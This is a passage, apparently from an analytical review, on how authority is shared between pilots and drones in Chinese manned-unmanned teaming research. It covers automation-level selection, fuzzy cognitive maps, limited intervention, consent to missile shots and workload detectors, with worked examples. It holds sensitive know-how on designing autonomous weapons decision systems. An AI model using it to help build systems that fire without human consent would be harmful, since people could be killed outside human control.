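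Liu and colleagues demonstrate this on target clustering, or sorting targets into groups. The human scored between 1.138 and 2.224, and the machine between 0.942 and 2.482. From these overlapping ranges, they calculate a likelihood of 0.538 that the human is at least as good as the machine. They subtract this from one, multiply by ten and round down, which gives level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation. The candidates are this level and its neighbours, levels 3 and 5.

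The paper's result for this step doesn't match its formula, which subtracts the human's lowest score from the machine's highest, divides the result by the combined width of the two ranges and subtracts that from one. With the printed scores, the formula gives 0.488 instead of 0.538, and the candidates become levels four to six. The mismatch may be just a misprint. But level six is the veto level, so a tiny difference in expert opinion can add a different consent rule to the candidates.

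To choose between levels three, four and five, three experts rated each one on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.351 |
| Reliability | 0.284 |
| Situation awareness | 0.227 |
| System cost | 0.074 |
| Risk of the decision | 0.037 |

Level four scored highest, at 0.409, against 0.296 for level five and 0.295 for level three. At level four, the machine suggests one way to group the targets and the human decides. The scores are a careful summary of three experts' opinions. Liu and colleagues did not test whether pilots work better at level four than at level five.

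These weights count workload more than nine times as heavily as the risk of a wrong decision. That may be reasonable for sorting targets into groups, because the pilot can correct a bad grouping later, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who fires a missile. The earlier step of assigning restricted decisions outright is therefore important, because it can keep weapons release out of the calculation. Liu and colleagues don't say which decisions the regulations restrict.

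They also choose the level while designing the system. They expect to revise it as commanders gain training and automation improves, but their method doesn't move a decision from the pilot to a drone during a flight.

### A worked example with four decisions

A system that shifts decisions between pilot and drones in flight has to account for how much the pilot can handle at that moment. This example uses invented numbers and a simple illustrative model that does not come from Zhong, Yao and Sun or any other paper.

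Suppose a pilot leads three drones and can handle 10 units of work in the next minute. Four decisions come up at once. Each has a workload cost and a benefit, which measures how much better the result should be if the pilot makes the decision himself. Any decision he doesn't take passes to the drones. The software looks for the set of decisions with the highest total benefit that fits within his 10 units:

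maximise Σ b<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub>, subject to Σ w<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub> ≤ 10

Here b<sub>k</sub> is the benefit of decision k and w<sub>k</sub> is its workload. The variable x<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the pilot takes the decision and 0 if the drones do.

| Decision (invented numbers) | Workload | Benefit if the pilot decides | Who decides, with no reserved decision | Who decides, if the pilot must decide on the shot |
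|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a route around a new radar | 3 | 2 | Drones | Drones |
| Confirm that a target is hostile | 5 | 8 | Pilot | Drones |
| Reassign a lost drone's jamming task | 4 | 5 | Pilot | Pilot |
| Fire a missile at the target | 6 | 7 | Drones | Pilot |
| **Pilot's total workload** | | | 9 | 10 |
| **Total benefit** | | | 13 | 12 |

All four decisions would take 18 units of the pilot's capacity, and the pilot can handle two at most. The best pair is confirming the target and reassigning the jamming task, which together take 9 units and bring a benefit of 13. The decisions on the route and the missile shot pass to the drones. Letting a drone decide to fire is an unintended result of the shot taking more of the pilot's capacity than confirming the target and bringing slightly less benefit.

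If a rule reserves the shot for the pilot, the shot takes 6 of his 10 units, and the best use of the other 4 is to reassign the jamming task. The total benefit falls from 13 to 12, a small loss by this measure. But the drones now confirm that the target is hostile, so the pilot decides whether to fire based on an identification he had no time to check.

Reserving both the identification and the shot would need 11 units, more than the pilot has, so one of them has to wait until the next minute. The simple model cannot represent this delay because it gives every decision to either the pilot or the drones. A system with reserved decisions therefore needs a third option, in which nobody decides yet and the drone holds its fire.

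Giving the shot a very large benefit, such as 100, keeps it with the pilot only while he has the 6 units of capacity it needs. If a missile warning cuts his capacity to 5, the software passes the shot to the drones, however large its benefit. If the shot were reserved for the pilot, it would wait until he had enough capacity.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate of the pilot's capacity. With 11 units instead of 10, he could both confirm the target and decide on the shot, and that would be the best choice even without a reservation. A small error in measuring his workload, which is itself a research problem, could therefore change who decides to fire.

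### Who consents to the shot

Task allocation doesn't determine the drone's level of authority either. When Zhou and colleagues' software sets X<sub>ij</sub> to 1 for a drone and an attack task, it commits the drone to that attack. X<sub>ij</sub> is 1 whether the shot is at the permission, veto or autonomous level. The model would need another variable or a separate rule on consent to distinguish these levels.

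One could argue that a commander who approves the plan has already consented to every attack in it. This argument is strongest when the target is a fixed radar station attacked soon after take-off, and weaker when the target can move or civilians may have arrived since the plan was made.

Reallocating tasks weakens the argument further. Suppose the commander approved an attack by drone 2, which is then shot down, and drone 3 wins the task by bidding in a contract net. The target is the same, but drone 3 may carry a different weapon, approach from another direction and arrive twenty minutes later. The designers have to decide whether the original approval passes to drone 3 with the task. For a target discovered after take-off, there is no earlier approval to pass on. If winning the task also counts as permission to fire, the bidding also authorises the attack.

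The 2014 procedure of Wan and colleagues offers part of an answer, because it links each target to a crewed aircraft as well as to a drone, so there would at least be a particular crew to receive the drone's requests. Wan and colleagues describe the crewed aircraft's control as "limited", which could mean that the crew approves every shot or that it leaves that decision to the drone.

Asking the pilot for consent also takes time. In the combat test by Zhou and colleagues, tasks have time windows, and the penalty factor for missing a window is ten times the factor for overloading an aircraft. If a drone reaches its target just before the window closes, waiting half a minute for the pilot could make the attack late. If the pilot must approve each shot, the planner should therefore add the pilot's response time to the length of every attack task and avoid plans in which several drones need approval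 at once.

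## Letting the pilot intervene in a drone's own decisions

If the pilot has to approve every action, several drones can end up waiting for one person. Limited intervention avoids this by letting the drone decide for itself, with the pilot stepping in only under defined conditions. Chen Jun, Zhang Xinwei, Xu Jia and Gao Xiaoguang, of Northwestern Polytechnical University, proposed such a scheme in *Human/unmanned-aerial-vehicle team collaborative decision-making with limited intervention*.

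The drone makes its decisions with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of weighted causal links between factors. How the network calculates affects what a pilot can correct and how late.

### How a fuzzy cognitive map reaches a decision

To build a map, a designer first lists the factors that bear on a decision, such as the threat, the remaining fuel and signs of a target. The possible decisions are factors too. Each factor has a value, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly it is present. The word "fuzzy" refers to the in-between values, such as 0.8 for a threat.

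The designer then draws arrows from causes to effects and gives each arrow a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight means that the first factor raises the second, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. The software updates all the values together, in steps, with this rule:

A<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = f(A<sub>i</sub>(t) + Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ji</sub>A<sub>j</sub>(t))

Here A<sub>i</sub>(t) is the value of factor i at step t, and w<sub>ji</sub> is the weight of the arrow from factor j to factor i. The software adds the weighted values of the factors that influence factor i to its current value, then applies the function f, which keeps the result within the allowed range. A simple f turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. Another common choice is a smooth S-shaped curve.

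When the values stop changing, the software picks the decision with the highest value. In some maps the values keep repeating in a cycle, so the designer also needs a stopping rule.

American engineers applied the idea to drones before Chen's group did. In *Fuzzy Cognitive Map-Based Hierarchical, Supervisory Mission Controls for UAVs*, Heiges and McMichael (2003) built mission controllers in which the factors were actions, events and the motives for acting. In their account, a drone's autonomy comes from how these factors interact, which the designer encodes in the network's layout and weights.

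At Northwestern Polytechnical, researchers first used the method to assess teams, with Chen, Gao and Yu's *Cooperative effect analysis of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle team* (2011) using a map to estimate how well a crewed aircraft and its drones would work together as conditions changed. In the 2015 scheme, the drone uses a map to decide what to do.

### A drone that searches or withdraws

The following example uses invented numbers and a much smaller map than a real drone would need. A drone is looking for a target near an enemy radar and can either continue the search or withdraw. The map has four factors and four arrows:

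| From | To | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a target | Continue the search | +0.5 | Signs of a target favour searching |
| Threat | Withdraw | +0.5 | A threat favours leaving |
| Continue the search | Withdraw | −0.5 | Each decision weakens the other |
| Withdraw | Continue the search | −0.5 | Each decision weakens the other |

The drone's sensors report 0.6 for signs of a target and 0.8 for the threat. Both decisions start at 0, and the software uses the simple form of f, which limits values to between 0 and 1.

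At the first update, the search gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and withdrawal gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. At the second, the signs of a target add another 0.30 to the search and withdrawal takes away 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, leaving the search at 0.40. Withdrawal rises to 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.65. After six updates, withdrawal is at 1 and the search is at 0, so the drone leaves.

Suppose the pilot knows that another aircraft has just destroyed the missile launcher beside the radar, but the drone doesn't. He lowers only the threat, from 0.8 to 0.2. If he does so before the first update, the search gets a much higher value than withdrawal. If the map is already running, the result depends on when he does it. Each cell in the next table gives the value of the search, then that of withdrawal.

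| Update | No correction | Correction after update 2 | Correction after update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.40 / 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.38 / 0.85 | 0.38 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.25 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.23 | 0.10 / 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.80 |
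| 8 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.89 |

After the second update, the correction turns the drone round. One update later, the same correction fails, and withdrawal goes on to reach 1.

This happens because the two decisions suppress each other, so whichever is ahead tends to pull further ahead. Once the threat is down to 0.2, each update multiplies withdrawal's lead by 1.5 and then subtracts 0.2, as long as neither value has hit a limit. The lead therefore grows if it is above 0.4, shrinks if it is below, and stays the same at exactly 0.4. Withdrawal leads by 0.25 after the second update and by 0.475 after the third. Once it has reached 1, even a threat of zero won't bring the search back.

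### Correcting a fact, a priority or the decision

When a pilot corrects a fact too late to change this drone's decision, he still has other ways to change it. He can override the decision itself by setting withdrawal back to 0. At the next update, the search gets 0.30 and withdrawal 0.10, and the drone ends up choosing the search.

The pilot can also change a priority. If he lowers the threat and also raises the weight on signs of a target from 0.5 to 1, search overtakes withdrawal at the sixth update. This is slower, and unless somebody restores the old weight, the drone will also take more risks in every later search. Overriding the decision affects only the present choice, but the drone keeps whatever wrong belief led to that choice unless the pilot corrects the belief too.

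The designer can also prevent the problem by using the smooth curve f(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). With the sensor values held constant, the uncorrected map settles with withdrawal at about 0.68 and the search at about 0.65, so the drone still leaves. But if the pilot then lowers the threat to 0.2, the search overtakes withdrawal at the next update, however long the map has been running.

The drawback of this version is a much smaller margin. The choice flips whenever the threat crosses 0.6, so a drone with a noisy sensor could turn back and forth. The first version settles firmly on a choice but is then hard to correct. A designer can get both stability and easy correction by using the first version and restarting its map from zero whenever the pilot changes a value.

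### The scheme of 2015

Chen Jun and his colleagues call the crewed aircraft the leader and the drones followers. In the 2015 paper, several aircraft at different levels of a hierarchy make decisions, each with only part of the information, and communications are limited. A leader therefore cannot simply collect everything the followers know and decide for them. The leader may also know things that a follower doesn't, which is a reason to let the leader correct the follower.

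The follower makes its own decisions using a layered model that combines two extensions of the basic map. In an agent-based map, separate pieces of software handle parts of the reasoning and pass their results to one another, so each part can use the method of calculation that suits it. In a dynamic map, the causal relations can change over time or with the situation. The four engineers say that the layered model lets the drone interact well with the outside world and makes its decisions "dynamic".

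The researchers designed three intervention strategies for the leader, which apply under different conditions and serve different levels of decision. The intervention is "limited" because the leader steps in at one of these levels and leaves the rest of the reasoning to the drone. These levels differ from the worked example's division into facts, priorities and decisions, but both are based on the observation that a pilot may want to correct part of a drone's decision without taking over all of it.

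Chen and his colleagues tested the scheme in simulation. They report that the drone adapted to changes in its surroundings and made full use of its ability to decide for itself. They also report that interventions at different levels reduced the leader's control workload and ensured that decisions were effective and feasible.

The workload result is plausible, since a leader who steps in now and then gives fewer orders than one who steers. But a pilot who has to judge whether to intervene must still follow what the drone is doing, and this takes attention even when he decides to do nothing. To find out whether the scheme makes a pilot's job easier, researchers would have to measure the effort of monitoring the drone as well as correcting it.

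"Ensuring" is also a strong word for a simulated result. An intervention improves a decision only if the pilot's assessment is more accurate than the drone's. In the worked example, the pilot is right about the launcher, but if he were wrong, the same correction would keep the drone in front of a working missile battery.

The paper has had more readers than the permission table of 2008. The university's record shows 17 citations in Scopus.

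### Silence lets the drone go ahead

Under limited intervention, as at the veto level, a drone carries on with its own decision if the pilot does nothing. The difference is that a pilot with a veto knows a decision is due, while one with limited intervention may learn of it only when he sees its effects.

It therefore matters whether the pilot or the software has to detect that a condition for intervening has arisen. If the pilot has to, he must keep watching every drone, and much of the saving in workload disappears. If the software alerts him, he can attend to other things, but it must then detect the situations it handles badly. It can do this when the sign is simple, such as two decisions with almost equal values, but not when the wrong decision has by far the highest value. In the example, withdrawal wins by 1 to 0 because of a threat that no longer exists, and nothing in the map's output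 shows that the decision needs checking.

This risk is usually tolerable for search and movement, because a drone that withdraws by mistake can come back. If the drone can also decide to attack, the pilot's silence has much more serious consequences. The summary of the 2015 paper mentions the drone's "autonomous decision-making" but does not list the decisions, so it does not show whether the modelled drone could fire on its own.

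The method lets a designer add "attack" to a map as easily as "withdraw", and Chen, Xu and Gao (2017) went on to build an agent-based map for attack decisions in *Autonomous attack decision-making of UCAV based on ABFCM model framework*. To reserve weapons release for the pilot, a designer has to add a lock outside the map that only the pilot can open, whatever value "attack" reaches. A large negative weight on "attack" wouldn't be enough, because other factors could outweigh it.

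### Later work on maps and limited supervision

Chen's group presented another version of limited intervention using fuzzy cognitive maps at a signal-processing conference in 2016. Other groups also adopted the method. *Interactive cooperative decision-making of manned-unmanned aerial vehicle combat system based on HFCM* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2021) bases its model of interactive decision-making on a variant of the fuzzy cognitive map.

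Zhao Zhe, Niu Yifeng and their colleagues came closer to dynamic authority allocation in work published in 2020 on joint surveillance by people and drones, where they used the maps to adjust the drones' level of autonomy. In the 2015 scheme, the drone works out what to do and the leader corrects it. In the later work, the software sets how much the drone should decide, so the person's share can shrink without his having chosen it. To correct that, a pilot would have to notice that his own role had changed.

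Adjustable autonomy also appears in research on team structure. *Design method of organizational structure for MAVs and UAVs heterogeneous team*, from Northwestern Polytechnical, treats who is connected to whom as a design problem. It scores a structure by its physical and "intelligent" resources, the network's efficiency and vulnerability, and how reliably the team carries out its tasks. One constraint is interaction latency, the delay in exchanges between members. This delay matters for intervention because a pilot may have the authority to correct a drone but be too far down the chain of messages to do it in time.

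Eight years after the 2015 paper, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) observe in *Research on MAV-UAV cooperative air combat maneuver decision* that most studies still assume a fully autonomous drone and that few consider manoeuvre under a crewed aircraft's limited supervision. Their model uses path planning instead of a fuzzy cognitive map. It divides the airspace into a grid and changes the grid's size and resolution as the fight moves, because planning on a fixed grid is inefficient in a large space. A standard route-finding method then produces a reference path, which guides a second search modelled on the behaviour of ants.

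In simulated fights, the method made better decisions about manoeuvre and won more often.

A more recent Chinese review, *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, covers military, medical and driving applications. It sorts shared decisions into human-led, machine-led and joint ones. Limited intervention is hard to place among these because the machine leads except when the pilot intervenes, and then the pilot leads, at least at the level where he steps in. Classifying a whole mission would depend on how often he intervened, which nobody knows before take-off.

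### Who sets the weights

Experts usually set the links in a fuzzy cognitive map. *Fuzzy Cognitive Map for Visual Servoing of Flying Robot* (Amirkhani, Shirzadeh and colleagues, 2016), which uses a map to steer a small four-rotor aircraft by camera, describes the links as the work of people who know the system. Chen, Gao and Yu see it as a merit of the method that it combines expert knowledge with calculation. An experienced pilot can say that a radar lock matters more than low fuel even if he can't write an equation for it.

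But the choice between searching and withdrawing can depend on a small difference in an expert's opinion. In the worked example, the arrow from threat to withdrawal has a weight of 0.5. If the expert had chosen 0.35, the threat of 0.8 would contribute 0.28 at each update, slightly less than the 0.30 from the signs of a target, and the drone would stay. Few experts could explain why the weight should be 0.5 rather than 0.35. The expert ratings that Liu, Chen and Kong used to choose a level of automation have the same weakness, but engineers have time to review the level their method produces, whereas a drone acts on its map within moments.

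Whoever sets the weights also takes part in the pilot's decisions. A commander willing to lose drones would want a low weight on threat, while one with few drones left would want a high weight. If an engineer fixes the weight years earlier, the drone will follow the engineer's idea of an acceptable loss. Unless the scheme lets the pilot change the weights, he can only correct the resulting decisions one at a time.

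Designers could instead fit the weights to data from exercises or simulations. The weights would then reflect whatever scored well there rather than an expert's guess, and there are few combat examples to check them against.

### Whether the pilot can follow the reasoning

A fuzzy cognitive map has an advantage over a neural network here because each arrow represents a claim that a pilot can understand and dispute, such as "a threat favours leaving". Lv and colleagues give special attention to the interpretability of deep learning in their 2024 review of manned-unmanned teaming, and *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* lists poor interpretability among the general limitations of artificial intelligence.

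Engineers can sometimes turn a map into plain rules. Chen, Gao and Ding, in *Application of fuzzy cognitive maps in fuel management*, built a map for the fuel of an airborne early-warning aircraft, with models of how much it burns during an interception task and on the return flight. They then extracted if/then decision rules, which they found reasonable and effective in their first simulations. The small map in the worked example reduces to one such rule, which a pilot could check at a glance. Because the map's weights are equal, a drone that starts from zero withdraws whenever the threat has a higher value than the signs of a target.

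This becomes harder as the map grows. Heiges and McMichael describe controllers in which each factor can influence all the others. Four factors can have 12 links between them, and 30 can have 870. No pilot will read the weights of 870 links during a fight, so he would need a display that picks out the few that determined the drone's decision, and he would have to trust the software that picked them.

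Clear links don't guarantee predictable behaviour, either. In the example, a drone doesn't come back once the threat has gone, because each of the two decisions keeps the other from changing. A pilot who had read all four arrows, each of them sensible, would probably still expect it to return, because a list of causes doesn't show the loop or the choice of f that produce this behaviour.

A readable map also cannot show that its inputs are true. "Threat: 0.8" gives the pilot the drone's estimate, but not whether the drone has misidentified a civilian radar as a military one. To correct the value, he needs an independent source, such as his own sensors or a report from another aircraft. Without one, he can follow the drone's reasoning but has no basis for changing it. His own understanding of the situation therefore limits what intervention can achieve. Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a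 way to estimate that understanding in *An Assessment Method of Pilot Situation Awareness in Manned/Unmanned-Aerial-Vehicles Team*.

### Whether a late intervention is still control

Under the 2015 scheme, a pilot can intervene effectively without intervening constantly. Chen and his colleagues found in simulation that decisions stayed sound when the pilot stepped in at the right level under the right conditions. This is a reasonable view of supervision, and people supervise one another in much the same way, as when a captain oversees a first officer without approving every hand movement.

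The comparison holds only if the supervisor has time to act. Computers update a small map very quickly. At ten updates a second, the pilot in the example would have less than a third of a second to correct the threat value before a correction stopped working, which is too short even to read the message. Restarting the map after each correction would let the new value take effect, but it would not undo what the drone had already done. A drone that has spent ten minutes flying home needs another ten to return, and the target may have moved by then.

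With a missile, the pilot can usefully intervene only until launch or soon after. If he may only correct the drone's decisions, the designers have to make the drone tell him of an intended attack and then hold its fire at least long enough for him to understand it, check the target and reply. If the drone also holds its fire when he doesn't reply, firing is now at the permission level, however the drone's other decisions are handled.

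## Using pilot workload and awareness to decide who acts

A pilot can correct a drone's decision only if he has attention to spare and knows what is happening. Software could check both and shift authority, giving routine work to the drones when the pilot is overloaded and bringing him back in when he has lost track of events. *Intervention decision-making in MAV/UAV cooperative engagement based on human factors engineering* (Zhong Yun and colleagues, 2018) bases the decision to intervene on human factors. Other Chinese groups have tried to measure or calculate a pilot's state.

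Either workload or situation awareness can be a problem when the other is not. A pilot evading a missile has a high workload but may know exactly where his drones are. A pilot whose drones have not required his input for twenty minutes has a low workload but may not know what they are doing. A system that tracks only workload would not detect the second problem.

### What a system could measure

The last column of this table gives simple examples of how a reading could change a drone's level of authority.

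| Method | What it measures | How often | How a reading could change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task count | Requests waiting for the pilot | Continuously | When the queue is too long, the drones settle routine requests themselves |
| Questionnaire | The pilot's own rating of the demands on him | After a task or a flight | Designers choose different levels for the next flight |
| Eye tracking | Where the pilot looks and for how long | Many times a second | If he hasn't looked at a drone's display for a set time, the drone stops and asks |
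| Heart signals | Heart rate and the variation between beats | At every beat, though variation takes a minute or so to estimate | A lasting change from his normal values passes routine work to the drones |
| Brain signals | Electrical activity at the scalp | Hundreds of times a second, usually judged over several seconds | Software classes his workload as high and passes routine work to the drones |
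| Computed model | Nothing about the pilot himself, only his tasks and displays | Whenever the inputs change | Software picks the level with the best predicted score |

Counting tasks requires no sensors, but a request to fire counts the same as a request to change altitude. More elaborate models weight the tasks. *System Architecture and Evaluation Method of Human-machine Collaboration in Flight Control System* (Che, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes IMPRINT, a US Army Research Laboratory tool that breaks a mission into small actions, links them in a network and estimates the resulting workload. Because such estimates depend on the tasks, a novice and a veteran with the same tasks get the same figure unless someone adjusts it.

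The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time demand, effort, performance and frustration. It records how hard the work felt, but pilots cannot fill it in during a fight, so it can only help researchers decide beforehand what level of workload should trigger a shift in authority.

Eye tracking comes closest to measuring awareness, because a pilot who hasn't looked at a message probably doesn't know what it says, although one who has looked may still not understand it. *Eye tracking analysis to assess the mental load*, a systematic review, found that drone operators' gaze patterns can reveal when their workload is high and what distracts them.

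Brain signals might show overload before the pilot makes a mistake. One technique measures the brain's brief response to an event, such as a sound. In *Task-independent auditory probes reveal changes in mental workload*, 51 students trained on a simulated four-rotor drone for ten days while sounds unrelated to the task played in the background. Someone absorbed in flying should have less attention left for the sounds, so the brain's response to them should indicate workload without adding to it.

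Other researchers are building software to read such signals as they arrive. At Beihang University, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLNet*, present a small neural network that classifies pilots' cognitive load in real time. Engineers at the state aircraft maker AVIC and in Nanjing use brain signals for the same purpose in *Research on Pilot Workload Identification Based on EEG Time Domain* (2026). At the Beijing Institute of Technology, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Neural Signature and Decoding of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operators in Emergency Scenarios*, detect a drone emergency from its operator's brain signals. Software could use this method to detect that the operator has noticed a problem before he touches a control.

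All of these detectors need equipment on or near the pilot. Che and colleagues warn that wearing it can disturb test results.

### Experiments with people

The fullest account of a Chinese experiment on this kind of work is *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* (2022), by Xue, Zhang and Zhang of Northwestern Polytechnical University. They tested 30 students with some knowledge of aviation, 14 women and 16 men. The students had to keep their own aircraft's pitch, roll and engine speed within limits while they watched two drones and a radar screen. If a drone strayed out of its box, they clicked on it to bring it back. If a red aircraft appeared on the radar, they clicked on it to destroy it.

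The tasks had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, a red light signalled a problem and an arrow marked the correction. The middle level had only the light, and the hardest had neither. In half of the trials, the students had a time limit of two seconds for easy tasks, three for medium ones and four for hard ones. They used either a touchscreen or an ordinary screen, and they rated their workload on a NASA-TLX scale from 0 to 10.

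Both the time limit and harder tasks raised the workload ratings significantly. The time limit also made the students faster and less accurate. The type of screen made little difference, except that the touchscreen was physically more demanding.

The time limit also changed the kind of mistake the students made. They noticed every problem when they had no limit, but with one, more than half of their errors were problems they had not noticed. Some of this increase may come from the deadline itself, because a student with unlimited time will eventually notice most things. But a veto also has a deadline, and a pilot who notices the message a second late can no longer object.

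Errors rose most, by 35%, in the easiest tasks. Xue and colleagues suggest that detailed prompts may do harm when time is very short. But the easiest tasks also had the shortest deadline, so the experiment cannot show whether the time pressure or the ease of the tasks was responsible. If it was the time pressure, showing an overloaded pilot more advice could worsen his performance.

The participants were students and faced no enemy fire, but the experiment still provides actual workload ratings from people doing roughly the pilot's job, flying one aircraft while supervising others. The division of work never changed, so the experiment did not test whether passing tasks to the drones would have helped.

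Brain measurements have given less clear results. *Event-related potential characteristics of human/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative commanders* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared brain responses at low and high workload in people commanding a mixed team. Its statistical tests have 16 degrees of freedom, which implies 17 participants. The P300, a response roughly 300 milliseconds after an event, differed significantly between workloads at two of the six scalp positions tested, one on each side of the forehead. The earlier P200 response did not differ significantly at any of the four positions tested.

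The two significant differences were in opposite directions, with the P300 value lower under low workload than under high workload at the left position and higher at the right. A trigger therefore couldn't use a simple rule such as "a small P300 means overload". The p-values were 0.033 and 0.026, and neither difference would remain significant after the usual correction for testing six positions. Other researchers can check these results, but a designer could not yet use them to set a threshold.

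Che and colleagues, who work mainly at AVIC's flight-control institute in Xi'an, studied how five trained drone pilots recovered from a spin, in which an aircraft has stalled and rotates as it falls. Software combined each pilot's commands with the machine's in a proportion set beforehand. The pilots' workload scores fell and more recoveries succeeded. Five people is a small sample, and sharing the controls of one aircraft is different from supervising several. The study also used workload to evaluate the shared control afterwards, not to trigger changes to it in flight.

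Several recent studies test the cockpit display rather than the division of authority. *Evaluation of Intelligent Auxiliary Information Presentation Mode for Collaborative Flight Formation* (2025), from Beihang, starts from the premise that combining many sources of information on a pilot's screen often overloads him and reduces his awareness. *A study on design and multimodal evaluation of intuitive interfaces* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), conducted at the Air Force Engineering University, compares a traditional display with a more intuitive one using response times, accuracy, eye movements and brain signals.

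Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing optimal interaction for a cooperative operation interface of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle*, compared key presses with touch gestures and voice commands. The nine tasks included finding the radar warning system, checking a drone's payload and viewing weapon information, but none involved firing a weapon. In a questionnaire, people rated how usable they found each method, for example whether it was clumsy or easy to learn. The questionnaire did not measure workload, though a usable interface may well reduce it.

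Other claims about workload in this literature often have weaker support. *Human/unmanned-aerial-vehicle team collaborative decision-making with limited intervention* reports a lighter control load for the leader, based on simulation rather than measurements from pilots. The 2008 comparison of three levels of control at least had people rate the arrangements they had used.

### A computed model of awareness

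Chen Jun, who led the work on limited intervention, and three colleagues also tried to calculate pilots' awareness in *An Assessment Method of Pilot Situation Awareness in Manned/Unmanned-Aerial-Vehicles Team*. They follow the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and predicting. Their model first estimates how a pilot divides his attention and then how far he gets through these three steps.

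The pilot can attend to four kinds of information: his own aircraft's readings, the battlefield, the drones' decisions and the results of their tasks. The attention that item i attracts is

A<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i</sub> × p<sub>i</sub> × μ<sub>i</sub> × S<sub>i</sub> × E<sub>i</sub><sup>−1</sup>

Here B<sub>i</sub> is how likely an item of information is to appear, μ<sub>i</sub> is its importance, and p<sub>i</sub> is the chance that the pilot judges that importance correctly. S<sub>i</sub> is how much the item stands out on the display, and E<sub>i</sub> is the effort of moving the eyes or head to see it. Dividing each A<sub>i</sub> by their total gives the item's share of attention, f<sub>i</sub>.

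Under manual control, for instance, the aircraft's readings get 0.85 for likelihood, 0.8 for importance, 0.5 for prominence and 0.1 for ease of viewing, which multiply to 0.034. The battlefield gets 0.15, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.003. p<sub>i</sub> is the same for both, so it cancels out. The pilot therefore spends about 92% of his attention on the aircraft's readings and 8% on the battlefield.

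The model then takes two more chances for each item. The first, u<sub>i</sub>, is the chance that the pilot understands an item he has perceived, and the second, k<sub>i</sub>, is the chance that he can predict what follows from an item he has understood. There are four possible outcomes, each with a score: he misses the item, perceives it without understanding it, understands it without predicting, or predicts correctly. The paper does not print the scores, but 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 reproduce nearly all of its results. With those values,

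awareness = Σ f<sub>i</sub> × [0.2(1 − u<sub>i</sub>) + 0.5u<sub>i</sub>(1 − k<sub>i</sub>) + u<sub>i</sub>k<sub>i</sub>]

Chen and colleagues apply this to five levels of autonomy. Their consent level corresponds to the permission level, and their exception level to veto.

| Level | What the pilot attends to most | Chance of understanding it | Chance of then predicting | Awareness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
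| Manual control | His own aircraft (92%) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.320 |
| Command control | The battlefield (74%) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Consent | The drones' decisions (55%) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.473 |
| Exception | The drones' decisions (50%) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.395 |
| Full autonomy | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the printed totals seem slightly wrong. The scores above give 0.361 for command control and 0.415 for exception. These corrections do not change the order of the five levels.

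Chen and colleagues conclude that a pilot who needs to keep a high level of awareness can switch to consent or exception. This is sensible, since someone who has to judge a drone's plans will probably learn more about them than someone who is busy flying or has been left out altogether. But the study involved no pilots, and most of its conclusion is built into the model's assumptions. The attention shares always add up to one, so the final score is a weighted average of the items' scores. Under manual control, both items have a 0.3 chance of understanding and a 0.2 chance of prediction, so the result is 0.32 however the pilot divides his attention. Consent comes out best mainly because the researchers gave it the highest chances of understanding and prediction.

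The zero for full autonomy has the same origin. All the inputs at that level are zero, so the formula for attention shares would divide zero by zero. A real pilot with fully independent drones could still glance at their positions on a map.

The model has no term for workload either, so a pilot in a quiet cruise would get the same awareness score as a pilot being chased by a missile at the same level. It can be used to compare arrangements before a flight, but not to detect when a pilot has lost track of a drone.

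To make it a trigger, engineers could replace the calculated attention shares with readings from an eye tracker. They would also have to run experiments to estimate the chances that a pilot understands the situation and can predict how it will develop, for example by freezing a simulator without warning and asking pilots where each drone is and what it will do next.

### False alarms and rapid switching

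*Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* cites earlier detectors based on brain signals. One identified four mental states in seven pilots with 75% accuracy, and another reached 82.6% on pilots whose data it had not been trained on. A third distinguished low, normal and high workload in ten pilots with an average accuracy of 86.13%. Detectors this accurate can still raise more false alarms than true ones. The paper also notes that most such research has used simulated flight.

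Suppose an overload detector gives a reading every ten seconds and is right 86% of the time, whether or not the pilot is overloaded. The pilot is overloaded for six minutes of a one-hour mission. The detector correctly raises the alarm on about 31 of the 36 readings in those six minutes, and wrongly raises it on about 45 of the other 324. Roughly three alarms in five are false, and if every alarm passes work to the drones, each false one takes away tasks the pilot was handling well.

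Che and colleagues list a high false-positive rate for rare dangers as one obstacle to adopting cockpit assistants. A system can wait for several high readings in a row before it acts, which removes many isolated errors but delays the response to real overload. It can also combine different kinds of evidence. In *Improving pilot mental workload evaluation with combined measures*, researchers varied the number of indicators on a head-up display and recorded 12 people's performance, ratings, heart and brain signals, and eye movements. Performance and ratings tracked the changes in workload well.

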